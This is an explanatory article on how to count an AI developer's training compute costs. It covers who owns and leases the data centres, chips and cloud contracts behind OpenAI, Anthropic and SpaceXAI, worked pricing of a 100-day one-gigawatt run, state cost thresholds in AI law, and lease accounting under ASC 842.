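# Owned and leased computing power in an AI developer's training budget

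## The companies behind a training cluster

Most of the largest AI models are trained on computers that their developers do not own. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rent nearly all of their computing power from cloud companies, which pay for the chips and buildings or have lenders who do. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its own data centres. It now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, under the name SpaceXAI, and this year it began renting some of its machines to competitors.

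When a developer trains a model on machines that belong to someone else, there are several ways to measure what it spent. One could count the rent for the months of the training run, the full price of the machines, or only the part of that price that the run used up. If one counts only the developer's own capital expenditure (capex, meaning money spent on assets that last for years, such as chips and buildings), the total may be close to zero.

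### Runs, clusters and gigawatts

A training run produces a model, which starts as a very large set of numbers with no useful content. Chips pass batches of text and other data through the model, measure how far its predictions miss, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. This would take lifetimes on one chip, so developers divide the work among many thousands of accelerators, the specialised AI chips that Nvidia sells as GPUs, Google as TPUs and Amazon as Trainium. A cluster is a set of accelerators networked closely enough to train one model together. A frontier run is the final training run of a model at or near the largest scale of its time.

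Training has to share machines with research experiments and inference, which is the running of finished models for users. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its computing in 2025 for research and training and about half for inference. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research and training computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer's whole fleet therefore sets an upper limit on the computing it could put into one run, but the actual amount is probably well below that limit.

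Companies usually give the size of a fleet or a site in gigawatts of electrical power. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, about what a mid-sized city such as San Diego draws. Companies measure size by power because the power connection takes years to arrange and limits how many chips the buildings can hold, whereas the chips change with every generation and the tenant may not have chosen them yet. Capacity in gigawatts also gives a rough idea of cost. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares that figure with the prices in builders' contracts.

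Power is only a rough measure of computing, though. Some figures cover only the power that reaches the computers, while others cover the whole facility, including cooling, which Epoch AI puts 20 to 50% higher. Differences between chip generations matter even more. To compare them, Epoch AI converts every fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, holds 818,000 H100-equivalents on 1,037 megawatts of computer power, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis holds 1,112,000 on 946 megawatts, or about 50% more computing per megawatt. OpenAI's computing has also grown faster than its power. Its power grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, a bit less than tenfold, while its estimated computing grew about seventeenfold.

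### From the power line to the cloud contract

A training cluster may have five or six owners, though newspaper headlines about a new cluster tend to name only one company. In *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)*, Global Data Center Hub (2026) recommends asking which layer each company owns.

The bottom layer is land with power. A local utility usually supplies the electricity, and a data-centre developer (a property business, not an AI developer) holds the site, the permits and the grid connection. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that such a site is worth much more than an empty field of the same size, because grid connections and permits are scarce. Some companies bypass the grid. SpaceXAI is building its own 1.2-gigawatt power plant, according to Morales's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (2026).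 Some of Anthropic's planned sites will burn natural gas on the premises, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel.

An AI developer can own the building, with its wiring and cooling, as SpaceXAI does at Colossus 2, but often a landlord owns it. In August 2026, OpenAI agreed to lease a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Two months earlier, Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, had described the deal as completing a shift from building to renting. The building costs less than the computers. JLL, a property firm, forecast an average construction cost for 2026 of $11.3 million per megawatt, excluding the computers, or $11.3 billion per gigawatt. That is less than a quarter of Huang's $50 billion, though JLL's average covers data centres of every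 kind, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the order of magnitude.

Most of the money is spent on the third layer, the accelerators and the network that joins them, which also has the widest range of possible owners. Amazon owns the chips that Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, while SpaceXAI bought its own chips. In a newer arrangement, a special purpose vehicle (a company created for one transaction) borrows from investors, buys the chips and leases them to the AI developer.

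Somebody also has to install the machines, replace the ones that fail and keep the site running. The owner of the chips often does this itself, but it can hire a specialist such as Fluidstack, which develops and operates data centres for Anthropic.

The top layer is the cloud service, which consists of the software and the contract that let a customer use machines without managing them. Two kinds of company sell it. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out accelerators. The seller may not own the machines. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets some capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers.

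In its current expansion, Anthropic will use TPUs and data centres that other companies own. Epoch AI traced the financing of more than a gigawatt of TPUs and of five data-centre sites to house them. A vehicle called AI XPV Platform owns the TPU racks, which it bought with money borrowed from funds and banks, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Separate project companies own the buildings. At one site, Lake Mariner, these companies belong to the data-centre developer TeraWulf, which has committed to finish construction. Fluidstack rents the completed space and supplies it to Anthropic. Google, which gains when more of its TPUs go into service, has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

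### Buyers, builders and suppliers

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic 1.2 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. SpaceXAI builds its own capacity, while OpenAI and Anthropic each buy theirs from several suppliers, most of which sell to both.

- **Microsoft** supplies OpenAI through its Azure cloud under a large commitment from October 2025, and it also supplies Anthropic, in which it has invested.
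- **Amazon** is one of Anthropic's two main suppliers and an investor in it, and since November 2025 it has supplied OpenAI as well, under an arrangement that the two companies enlarged in February 2026.
- **Google**, the other main supplier and also an investor, provides Anthropic with TPUs while competing with it through Gemini, and it signed a cloud deal with OpenAI in 2025.
- **Oracle** owns the chips at sites of OpenAI's Stargate programme such as Abilene, Texas, and in November 2026 declared its side of the contract fully funded, as Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, reported.
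- **CoreWeave**, the largest neocloud, is one of OpenAI's principal suppliers and took on Anthropic as a customer in April 2026.

SpaceX is now a supplier too. In the spring of 2026, it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 (its older Memphis site) and part of Colossus 2. Google has since become a tenant as well.

In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft need accelerators for their own AI products and could supply themselves first. Its response is a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners will secure the land, power and buildings and run the sites, and Anthropic will lease what it needs from them without going through a hyperscaler. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes this as Anthropic setting up its own data centres, which is true only in a limited sense because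 Anthropic will not own most of what it uses there.

### Two ways to miscount

Anthropic's own capex leaves out almost all of its spending on computing. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), which draws its figures from the prospectus, reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and $8.9 billion, eighteen times as much, on computing and infrastructure. The larger figure includes the cost of serving customers, so it is not a training budget. Anthropic had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. An analyst who looked only at capex would correctly conclude that one of the three or four largest users of accelerators in the world had bought hardly any, but would wrongly conclude that it could not afford a frontier run.

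The shortcut worked acceptably for xAI before the merger, when it was the only large stand-alone developer that owned most of the computing power it used. It works less well now because part of what SpaceX spends on chips pays for machines that Anthropic and Google use.

Assigning all of a supplier's spending to one developer overstates that developer's computing power, and the error can be large even within a single company. Google owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total. By its own account, about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers and businesses that use Gemini. The rest also has to run the systems that choose advertisements and videos. Epoch AI's median estimate for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, is 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a range from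 1.0 to 2.5 million. Based on the median, crediting DeepMind with all of Google's computing power would overstate its capacity about threefold. The wide range suggests that outsiders know little about how Google divides its capacity.

The overstatement is larger for an outside customer such as OpenAI. Microsoft's data centres serve OpenAI, Anthropic, thousands of ordinary cloud customers, and Microsoft's own AI researchers and products. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025 at 10 to 15%, and the combined share of the five best-supplied developers at probably less than half. AI capex worldwide was heading for $1 trillion a year in 2026, while OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing that year. The two sums are not exactly comparable, because one is for purchases and the other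 is for rent, but a twentyfold gap still clearly shows an overstatement.

Using the total of signed contracts instead of capex creates other problems. A company that leases a data centre often resells the capacity as a cloud service, so adding its lease to its customer's cloud contract can count the same money twice. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) lists the two in separate tables for this reason. The totals also cover many years. Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2026 listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, of which $70.7 billion was due within twelve months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

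A smaller question is whether to count the machines on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not control the machines. Counting them would raise OpenAI's total by perhaps a quarter, and Epoch AI calls their inclusion debatable. They seem easier to exclude from a training budget, because OpenAI cannot take them from Microsoft's customers to use in a training run.

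### Why the count matters

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on the size of future training runs, which depends on what a developer can pay for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that if the trend held, the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At Colossus 2's computing power per gigawatt, that run would need a little over 2 gigawatts and, at Huang's price, about $100 billion of infrastructure. Newer chips would need less power, so this estimate is rough and probably high. A forecaster who started from Anthropic's capex would still rule out such a run for decades, while one who started from its suppliers' combined capex would find it affordable several times over, and neither would learn much about Anthropic. The capacity may well arrive on another company's books. Oracle owns the chips at OpenAI's Stargate site in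 New Mexico, where Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028.

Legislators have also had to decide how to measure training costs. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing and cost more than $100 million. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, also had a $100 million test. If such a test counted only capital expenditure, a developer could avoid it by renting computing. SB 1047 prevented this by valuing the computing at average market prices for cloud capacity, regardless of who owned the chips.

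## Four ways to price one training run

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on a cluster that draws 1 gigawatt. The chips and buildings cost about $46 billion. Over the 100 days, they lose about $2.1 billion in value and use $0.1 billion of electricity, for a total of about $2.2 billion. A customer that rented the same capacity at the price OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay Oracle would pay about $3.65 billion for the 100 days, but to get that price it would have to sign a five-year contract worth about $67 billion. The four prices for this run therefore range from about $2.2 billion to $67 billion, a factor of about thirty.

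### What each measure is for

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | chip price + building price | How much capital did someone have to raise before the run could start? |
| Amortised cost | (chip price ÷ chip life + building price ÷ building life) × days ÷ 365 + electricity | How much did the run use up? |
| Rental price | yearly rent per gigawatt × gigawatts × days ÷ 365 | What would a customer pay for those days? |
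| Full contract | yearly rent per gigawatt × gigawatts × years of contract | How much did the developer have to promise to get the machines? |

"Chips" here includes the servers and the network around them. Cloud companies usually quote rent per chip-hour (one chip for one hour), so the rental price is that rate times the number of chip-hours.

The purchase price is the right figure for judging who can enter the business, but for OpenAI and Anthropic, other companies put up most of the money. For a developer that owns no chips, the nearest equivalent is the price of the full rental contract. A supplier that bought a gigawatt of chips for a 100-day customer would have to find other customers for the next several years, so suppliers want years of rent promised in advance, even if the developer plans only one large run.

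Amortised cost allows a fair comparison between a developer that owns its machines and one that rents them, but the analyst has to guess how long the chips will stay useful. The rental price requires no such guess from the analyst, because the supplier has already built its own into the price, along with interest, staff costs, idle time and profit.

None of the four methods includes the cost of the developer's own researchers. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that staff salaries and equity made up 29 to 49% of the cost of developing four well-known models, including GPT-4.

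### A 100-day run on 1 gigawatt

The prices of chips and buildings in this example come from Anthropic's current expansion. Epoch AI found that lenders had committed $34.5 billion for a little over 1 gigawatt of TPU systems, and $15.2 billion for buildings to hold 1.43 gigawatts of computers, which is $10.6 billion per gigawatt. The example rounds the chips to $35 billion and spreads their cost over five years, the length of Anthropic's lease. It spreads the buildings over 20 years and prices electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour. The amortised cost is then:

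- Chips: $35 billion ÷ 5 × 100/365 = $1.92 billion
- Buildings: $10.6 billion ÷ 20 × 100/365 = $0.15 billion
- Electricity: 1,000 megawatts × 2,400 hours × $50 = $0.12 billion
- Total: $2.18 billion

Chips make up almost nine tenths of the total, so errors in the other inputs have little effect on it. Using the average American industrial electricity price of about $83 per megawatt-hour, as Epoch AI does in a model of a one-gigawatt data centre, would add only $80 million to the cost of the run.

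The best-known reference point for rent is Oracle's contract with OpenAI. ITPro's *Oracle is reaping the rewards of OpenAI’s compute power spending spree*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, put it at $300 billion from 2027, an average of $60 billion a year, which implies five years. If the contract covers 4.5 gigawatts, the figure usually given for the deal, OpenAI will pay $13.3 billion per gigawatt-year. At that rate, one gigawatt costs $3.65 billion for a hundred days and $67 billion for five years.

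Renting therefore costs about $1.5 billion more than the amortised cost of owning. Part of this difference is the cost of borrowing, which the amortised figure leaves out. In the first year, when the owner still owes nearly all of the $45.6 billion spent on chips and buildings, interest at 6% comes to $0.75 billion over 100 days, or half the difference. If the owner repays the loans in equal instalments over the life of the assets, interest averages about $0.47 billion per 100 days, or a third of the difference. The remaining $0.7 to $1.0 billion covers Oracle's maintenance, staff, taxes and profit, and the risk that the tenant fails.

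The example's building figure is too low because it counts only loans and leaves out the money that the owners put in themselves. This matters little. Epoch AI earlier estimated the cost of everything other than computing hardware at $14 billion per gigawatt, and using that figure would add about $50 million to the cost of the run.

A larger problem is that the two gigawatt figures may measure different things. The figure for the building loans counts the power that reaches the computers, while Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts may cover whole facilities, including cooling. Epoch AI puts the construction cost of a typical site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. If Oracle's figure is for whole facilities, OpenAI gets 3.0 to 3.75 gigawatts of computers for its money, assuming the usual 20 to 50% overhead. The rent for our run would then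 be $4.4 to $5.5 billion.

The chips may also differ, because Oracle will fill a contract that starts in 2027 with newer ones than Anthropic is now installing. Newer chips tend to cost more per gigawatt. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's GB200 systems, including the buildings. Nvidia's own figure was $50 to $60 billion, and Bernstein thought Nvidia was probably looking ahead to later generations. If Oracle pays something closer to Nvidia's figure, its costs will be higher and its profit smaller than the example assumes.

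### What the supplier keeps

A fuller estimate of the owner's cost gives some idea of the supplier's margin. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, in a breakdown dated May 2026, puts the initial capital for a one-gigawatt site at $38 billion and the running costs at $0.9 billion a year. The estimate assumes that a hyperscaler owns the site and fills it with Nvidia GB200 systems.

Epoch AI converts capital into a yearly cost by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor. This factor is the fixed yearly payment, per dollar of capital, that repays the dollar over the asset's life and gives lenders and shareholders their expected return. For an asset that lasts *n* years and an expected return of *r*, the factor is *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*). Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for the facility. An owner therefore has to recover 24 cents a year on each dollar of servers, compared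 with 20 cents under the example's five-year straight-line method.

The result is $8.5 billion per gigawatt-year, or $2.3 billion for the 100-day run. This is only slightly above the simple amortised figure, even though it includes interest, maintenance, staff and taxes, because Epoch AI assumes lower hardware and building costs. Oracle's price is 57% higher than this cost, so about 36% of what OpenAI pays would remain after Oracle had covered all its costs, including a normal return on its capital.

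That margin depends heavily on how long the chips last. If they are worth nothing after three years, Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion and the margin nearly disappears. If they last seven years, the cost falls to about $7 billion and the margin rises to 47%. Oracle cannot yet know where in this range its actual margin will fall.

### Are cloud prices still twice the owner's cost?

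Analysts often estimate the cost of a run from cloud prices because these are public. Cottier and colleagues provide the standard evidence on how much such estimates overshoot. They applied three of the four measures to leading models released up to the end of 2023, but did not estimate the cost of the contracts behind the runs.

For the purchase price, they took the earliest known price of each chip, multiplied it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and multiplied it again by 1.23 to cover the network. For the amortised cost, they did not set a fixed life. They assumed instead that a chip loses value at the rate at which newer chips offer better performance for the money, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude, or 28%, a year. The amortised cost is approximately

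value of a chip at the start of training × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.14 × ln 10

and they then added electricity. The last two factors multiply to 0.32, slightly more than the true yearly loss, because the formula treats a curve as a straight line. For the rental price, they used the cloud company's rate for a three-year commitment. They had asked several cloud companies for quotes and found that real prices could be well below the published ones.

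"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, and that the run used up about $40 million of hardware value and electricity. Across 41 models, the amortised cost of a frontier run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9). If the trend continued, the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Using cloud prices instead gave almost the same growth rate, a factor of 2.5 a year, but costs were about twice as high on average.

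Cottier and colleagues could check their method against only two models with known costs. For BLOOM, an open model from 2022, the known figures implied about $1.2 million for the final run, between their amortised estimate of $0.8 million and their cloud estimate of $2.0 million. Meta's OPT-175B cost $1.98 million according to its developers' logbook, more than both the amortised estimate of $0.7 million and the cloud estimate of $1.5 million. They considered the amortised estimates for individual models accurate only to within a factor of three or four, or five for models trained on TPUs, but the growth rate is much more reliable.

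Only part of the twofold ratio is profit, because cloud companies also have to recover interest and the cost of the data-centre building from their customers, and the amortised estimates left out both.

For very large contracts such as Oracle's, a rent of one and a half to two times the owner's cost seems a reasonable guess, but it rests on one contract whose details are not public. In the worked example, the rent is 1.7 times the simple amortised cost and 1.6 times Epoch AI's full cost of ownership. With Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate, the same run on brand-new chips would use up about $3.1 billion of hardware value and $0.1 billion of electricity, and the rent would be only 1.1 times the owner's cost. If the chips were a year old at the start, the ratio would be about 1.5. If Oracle's gigawatts include cooling, however, the rent per gigawatt of computers is 1.9 to 2.4 times Epoch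 AI's cost.

The ratio for published prices is now higher than two. Bernstein's figures of $35 billion per gigawatt and $5.9 million per rack of 72 GPUs imply about 427,000 GPUs per gigawatt. The 100-day run would therefore use about 1 billion GPU-hours, so each dollar on the hourly price adds about $1 billion to the cost of the run. Oracle's price works out to $3.56 per GPU-hour. The table compares it with prices from 2026.

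| Price | Per GPU-hour | 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's full cost to an owner | $2.27 | $2.3 billion |
| Oracle's contract with OpenAI | $3.56 | $3.65 billion |
| Median posted price of the newest chips, November 2026 | $5.45 | $5.6 billion |
| Hyperscalers' posted prices, September 2026 | $6.88 to $14.24 | $7 to $15 billion |

The median comes from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks 75 suppliers, and the hyperscalers' range comes from the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Both are on-demand prices, which customers pay without committing to a term, whereas Cottier and colleagues used three-year prices. Sarı's group of newest chips also includes the RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers that frontier clusters don't contain. Even so, posted prices for new chips would overstate the owner's cost by about two and a half times, and hyperscalers' list prices would overstate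 it by three to six times.

Posted prices are also unstable. Sarı's median for the newest chips was $2.12 in October 2024. Tunguz (2026), citing a marketplace index, reports that the hourly price of Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks in the spring of 2026. Our run would cost less at $2.31 than under Oracle's contract, and about $1.4 billion more at $4.95. Neither price was really available for a cluster of this size. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent even an ordinary cluster to buying drugs. A signed contract is therefore much better evidence of what a gigawatt costs than a price list.

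### OpenAI's computing bill in 2024

Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 computing spending uses the rental measure. The company owned hardly any machines that year, so Epoch AI counted OpenAI's cloud bills and left out Microsoft's spending on data centres.

The figures came from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, so those for the last quarter were projections. OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research computing, but it had spread that cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed that the period was two years, which put the true 2024 bill for research computing at $2 billion and the total for research and training at $5 billion. Developers can therefore amortise even rent, so the computing cost in a company's accounts may differ from what it paid its suppliers that year.

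Epoch AI priced the training of GPT-4.5 in the same way. It estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges (each the square root of the low value times the high one) gives a cost of about $390 million. The low values give $130 million and the high values give $1.2 billion. Most of this uncertainty comes from the number of chips and the length of the run rather than from the price of a chip-hour.

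The estimate depends even more on what counts as training than on the price of computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final runs of OpenAI's released models at 9.6% of the $5 billion. It gives 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the money, because experiments leave chips idle more often. One person who says OpenAI spent $5 billion on training in 2024 and another who says $500 million may be using the same cloud prices and disagreeing only about whether experiments count.

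### Idle machines, later runs and cloud credit

The four measures give different answers when a developer leaves machines idle, uses them again or pays for them in an unusual way.

The amortised cost in the example covers only the 100 days of the run and leaves out idle time. If the owner can keep the cluster busy for only 70% of the year, and the cost of the idle days is spread over the busy ones, the chips and buildings cost $2.95 billion for the run instead of $2.07 billion. A customer that rents by the hour avoids this cost, which the supplier bears and tries to recover through its price. Under a take-or-pay contract, the developer bears the cost because it pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. The purchase price and the full contract already include every idle day, so adding an allowance for idleness to them would count it twice.

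An estimate of what it costs a company to keep a frontier cluster should include idle days, but an estimate of what one run used should not, because leaving machines idle in March does not improve the model trained in April.

The purchase price and the full contract value can mislead when a developer uses the same cluster for later runs. Five years of rent cover about eighteen runs of 100 days. Assigning the whole $67 billion to the first run would make the other seventeen look free, and assigning it to every run would count the same machines eighteen times. The purchase price has the same problem, as the twentyfold difference between the two figures for GPT-4 shows. To judge whether a developer can get a cluster, an analyst should count the purchase price or the contract once. Amortised cost or rent is better for estimating the cost of each run.

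Amortised cost is also harder to settle for later runs, because it depends on how the chips lose value. With straight-line depreciation, a run in the fourth year costs as much as the same run in the first. With Cottier and colleagues' method, it costs about 38% as much, because the chips have lost the rest of their value by then. Recent rents fit neither assumption very well. Sarı's median price for chips released between 2020 and 2023, such as the H100, rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, whereas a 28% yearly loss would have roughly halved it. The index's mix of suppliers changed over that time, so the rise may partly be an artefact. But old chips have clearly not become cheap to use, and a developer that trains on them gives up the chance to rent them out at a good price.

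Cloud credit mainly affects the rental measure. Suppose a supplier gives a developer 30% off in return for shares. The bill for our run falls from $3.65 billion to $2.56 billion, although the developer uses the same machines for the same time and has paid part of the price in shares. If the developer bought the credit a year earlier, its bill during the run may be zero. Neither case changes the purchase price or the amortised cost.

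The discounted bill is the right figure for a developer's cash position. An estimate of how large a run the developer can carry out should value the credit at the price the developer would otherwise have paid for the same capacity. A prepayment may already have settled part of the full contract, so adding unused credit to the total of signed contracts could count the same capacity twice.

### How lawmakers have priced computing

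A legal test based on a developer's actual bills would have all these weaknesses, and developers could exploit them. Lawmakers in California and New York based their cost tests on market prices instead.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have priced owned and rented machines alike at average cloud rates. It combined a $100 million cost test with a requirement of more than 10^26 calculations. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill's text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, required developers to use cloud prices from the start of training. A separate $10 million cost test applied to companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on extra data).

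New York's lawmakers adopted this approach in the RAISE Act and changed it twice in June 2025, in the days before they passed the act. The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), priced all the computing used to train a model at average American cloud prices. It used these costs to limit fines as well as to decide which developers the law covered. Large developers had to report their total computing cost to the attorney general every year, and they could be fined up to 5% of that cost for a first violation and 15% for later ones. A higher estimate of cloud prices would therefore have raised a developer's maximum fine.

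In the first amended text, the New York State Senate replaced these percentages with fixed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million and dropped the yearly report. It also changed "market prices" to "published market prices", which are easier to check but further from the privately negotiated prices that large developers pay.

The New York State Senate's final text, which both chambers passed, counted only the cost of the "final training run". If the earlier wording also covered experiments, which was unclear, this change could cut the countable cost by about 90%, based on Denain and Wu's estimates for OpenAI. The law's main duties applied only to developers that had also spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

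The New York definition probably required a developer that owned its machines to work out what its run would have cost in the cloud. It described computing cost as "the cost incurred to pay for compute", which suits a rented machine better than one bought years ago, but it required developers to calculate that cost from cloud prices and did not exclude owned hardware. On this reading, SpaceXAI and Anthropic would have reported about the same cost for the same run.

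The main practical weakness of both states' definitions was the word "average". In May 2026, Sarı found that hyperscalers charged three to six times as much as the cheapest neoclouds for the same GPU. A run priced at $40 million using a neocloud's lowest rates could therefore be priced at $120 million or more using a hyperscaler's, and the developer would choose which prices to average, as long as its choice was reasonable. Both states also fixed the price at the start of training, so in a spring like that of 2026, a developer that began a run in late April would have had to report about twice the cost of one that began the same run in early March.

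No such test applies now. New York enacted the act in December 2025, but in March 2026 Governor Hochul signed amendments that take effect on January 1, 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the old article, including its definition of computing cost. A frontier model is now any broadly useful model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes this as replacing the computing test for large developers with a revenue test, in line with California's SB 53, which is already in force.

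Neither law depends on who owns the machines or what a chip-hour costs. New York's revenue test includes the revenue of any company that controls the developer, so SpaceX's sales count towards SpaceXAI's total. Amazon's sales would count towards Anthropic's total only if Amazon controlled Anthropic, no matter how many Amazon chips Anthropic uses.

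## Owning, leasing and buying a service

New York's and California's rules no longer depend on who owns the machines, but American accounting rules do. When a developer signs a contract for a cluster, its accountants have to decide whether it has bought the machines, leased them or ordered a service. Their decision determines whether the cluster appears in the accounts as an asset and a debt, or only as a running cost. Reported capex always includes machines that the developer bought outright, and often nothing else.

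### The accounting test for a lease

The rules are in ASC 842, a standard from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets accounting rules for American companies. Under ASC 842, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset for a period in exchange for payment. The title of the contract makes no difference, so a "cloud services agreement" can contain a lease. The customer has to meet three conditions:

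1. There is an identified asset. This can be a particular set of racks or a physically separate part of something larger, such as one hall of a data centre. A right to 30% of a shared pool of chips does not qualify, because nobody can point to the chips that make up the 30%.
2. The customer is entitled to substantially all of the economic benefits from using the asset. A developer could fail this condition if the supplier may sell a large part of the cluster's hours to other customers and keep the money.
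3. The customer has the right to direct the asset's use. For a cluster, this means deciding which model to train, when to start a run and when to switch the machines to inference. The supplier can still cool and repair the machines.

ASC 842 illustrates the difference with two contracts for servers. In the first, a telecommunications company installs servers at a customer's premises to provide a network of an agreed quality. The company can reconfigure or replace the servers as it likes, and the customer makes no important decisions about them, so the customer is buying a service. In the second, a technology company installs a particular server and replaces it only if it breaks down, while the customer decides what to store on it and how to use it. This contract contains a lease. A developer with a dedicated training cluster is usually in much the same position as the second customer.

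### When the supplier can swap the machines

Suppose a developer reserves 1,000 racks of 72 GPUs for five years at $3.56 per GPU-hour, the price implied by Oracle's contract with OpenAI. It will pay about $2.2 billion a year. If the contract names the racks and the supplier can replace only those that fail, the contract probably contains a lease. Once the racks are ready, the developer records a debt equal to the present value of the rent, about $9.5 billion at 6% interest. The debt is smaller if the developer accounts separately for the part of the price that covers electricity and maintenance.

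A contract might instead promise 72,000 GPUs of the same type but let the supplier provide them from any of its data centres and move the developer between them at will. There may then be no identified asset, in which case the developer has bought a service, records no debt and reports the cost as it uses the machines. The supplier could still assign the developer the same 1,000 racks for all five years, and a model would train just as well on them.

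A contract clause that lets the supplier substitute machines counts only if the supplier has the practical ability to use it throughout the contract and would gain more from a swap than the swap would cost. A right to replace broken or outdated machines does not count. A customer that cannot readily tell whether the supplier's right meets these conditions must assume that it doesn't, which makes the contract more likely to be a lease.

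For a large training cluster, both requirements are hard to meet. Moving the developer in the example would leave 72,000 GPUs idle for perhaps three days. That is $18 million of computing at the contract price, not counting the cost of moving the data. A supplier with thousands of identical spare racks might accept that to make room for another customer, but few suppliers keep a spare cluster of that size, and a campus built for one tenant has no substitute. The clusters best suited to a frontier run are therefore probably the most likely to count as leases, while small or scattered capacity is more likely to count as a service.

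A company can also keep a lease off its balance sheet if the term is twelve months or less. Under ASC 842, the lease term includes only the period for which the contract binds the parties. SpaceX's original contract with Anthropic ran to May 2029, but either side could end it on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus as quoted by Willison (2026). If that contract contained a lease, its term for accounting purposes could have been as short as three months.

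### Where each contract appears

Longer leases come in two kinds. A finance lease is close to a purchase, while an operating lease is closer to ordinary rent. A lease is a finance lease if it meets any of these conditions:

- The customer will own the asset at the end.
- The customer has an option to buy the asset and is reasonably certain to use it.
- The lease covers the major part of the asset's remaining life, which companies usually take to mean 75%.
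- The present value of the payments is substantially all of the asset's value, usually 90%.
- The asset is so specialised that the supplier will have no other use for it afterwards.

A five-year chip lease can fall on either side of this line. If the chips last six years, the lease covers 83% of their life and is a finance lease. If they last seven years, it covers 71% and is an operating lease, unless it meets one of the other conditions for a finance lease. Uncertainty about chip life therefore affects the supplier's profit margin and can also change how its customer reports the same machines.

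| Arrangement | Balance sheet | Cash flow statement | Developer's capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Property and equipment | Investing | Yes |
| Finance lease | Asset and debt, once the machines are available | Principal under financing, interest under operating | Only if the company chooses to add it |
| Operating lease | Asset and debt, once the machines are available | Operating | No |
| Lease signed but not begun | Only a note to the accounts | Nothing yet, unless the developer prepays | No |
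| Purchase commitment for a service | Only a note, apart from any prepayment | Operating, as the developer pays | No |

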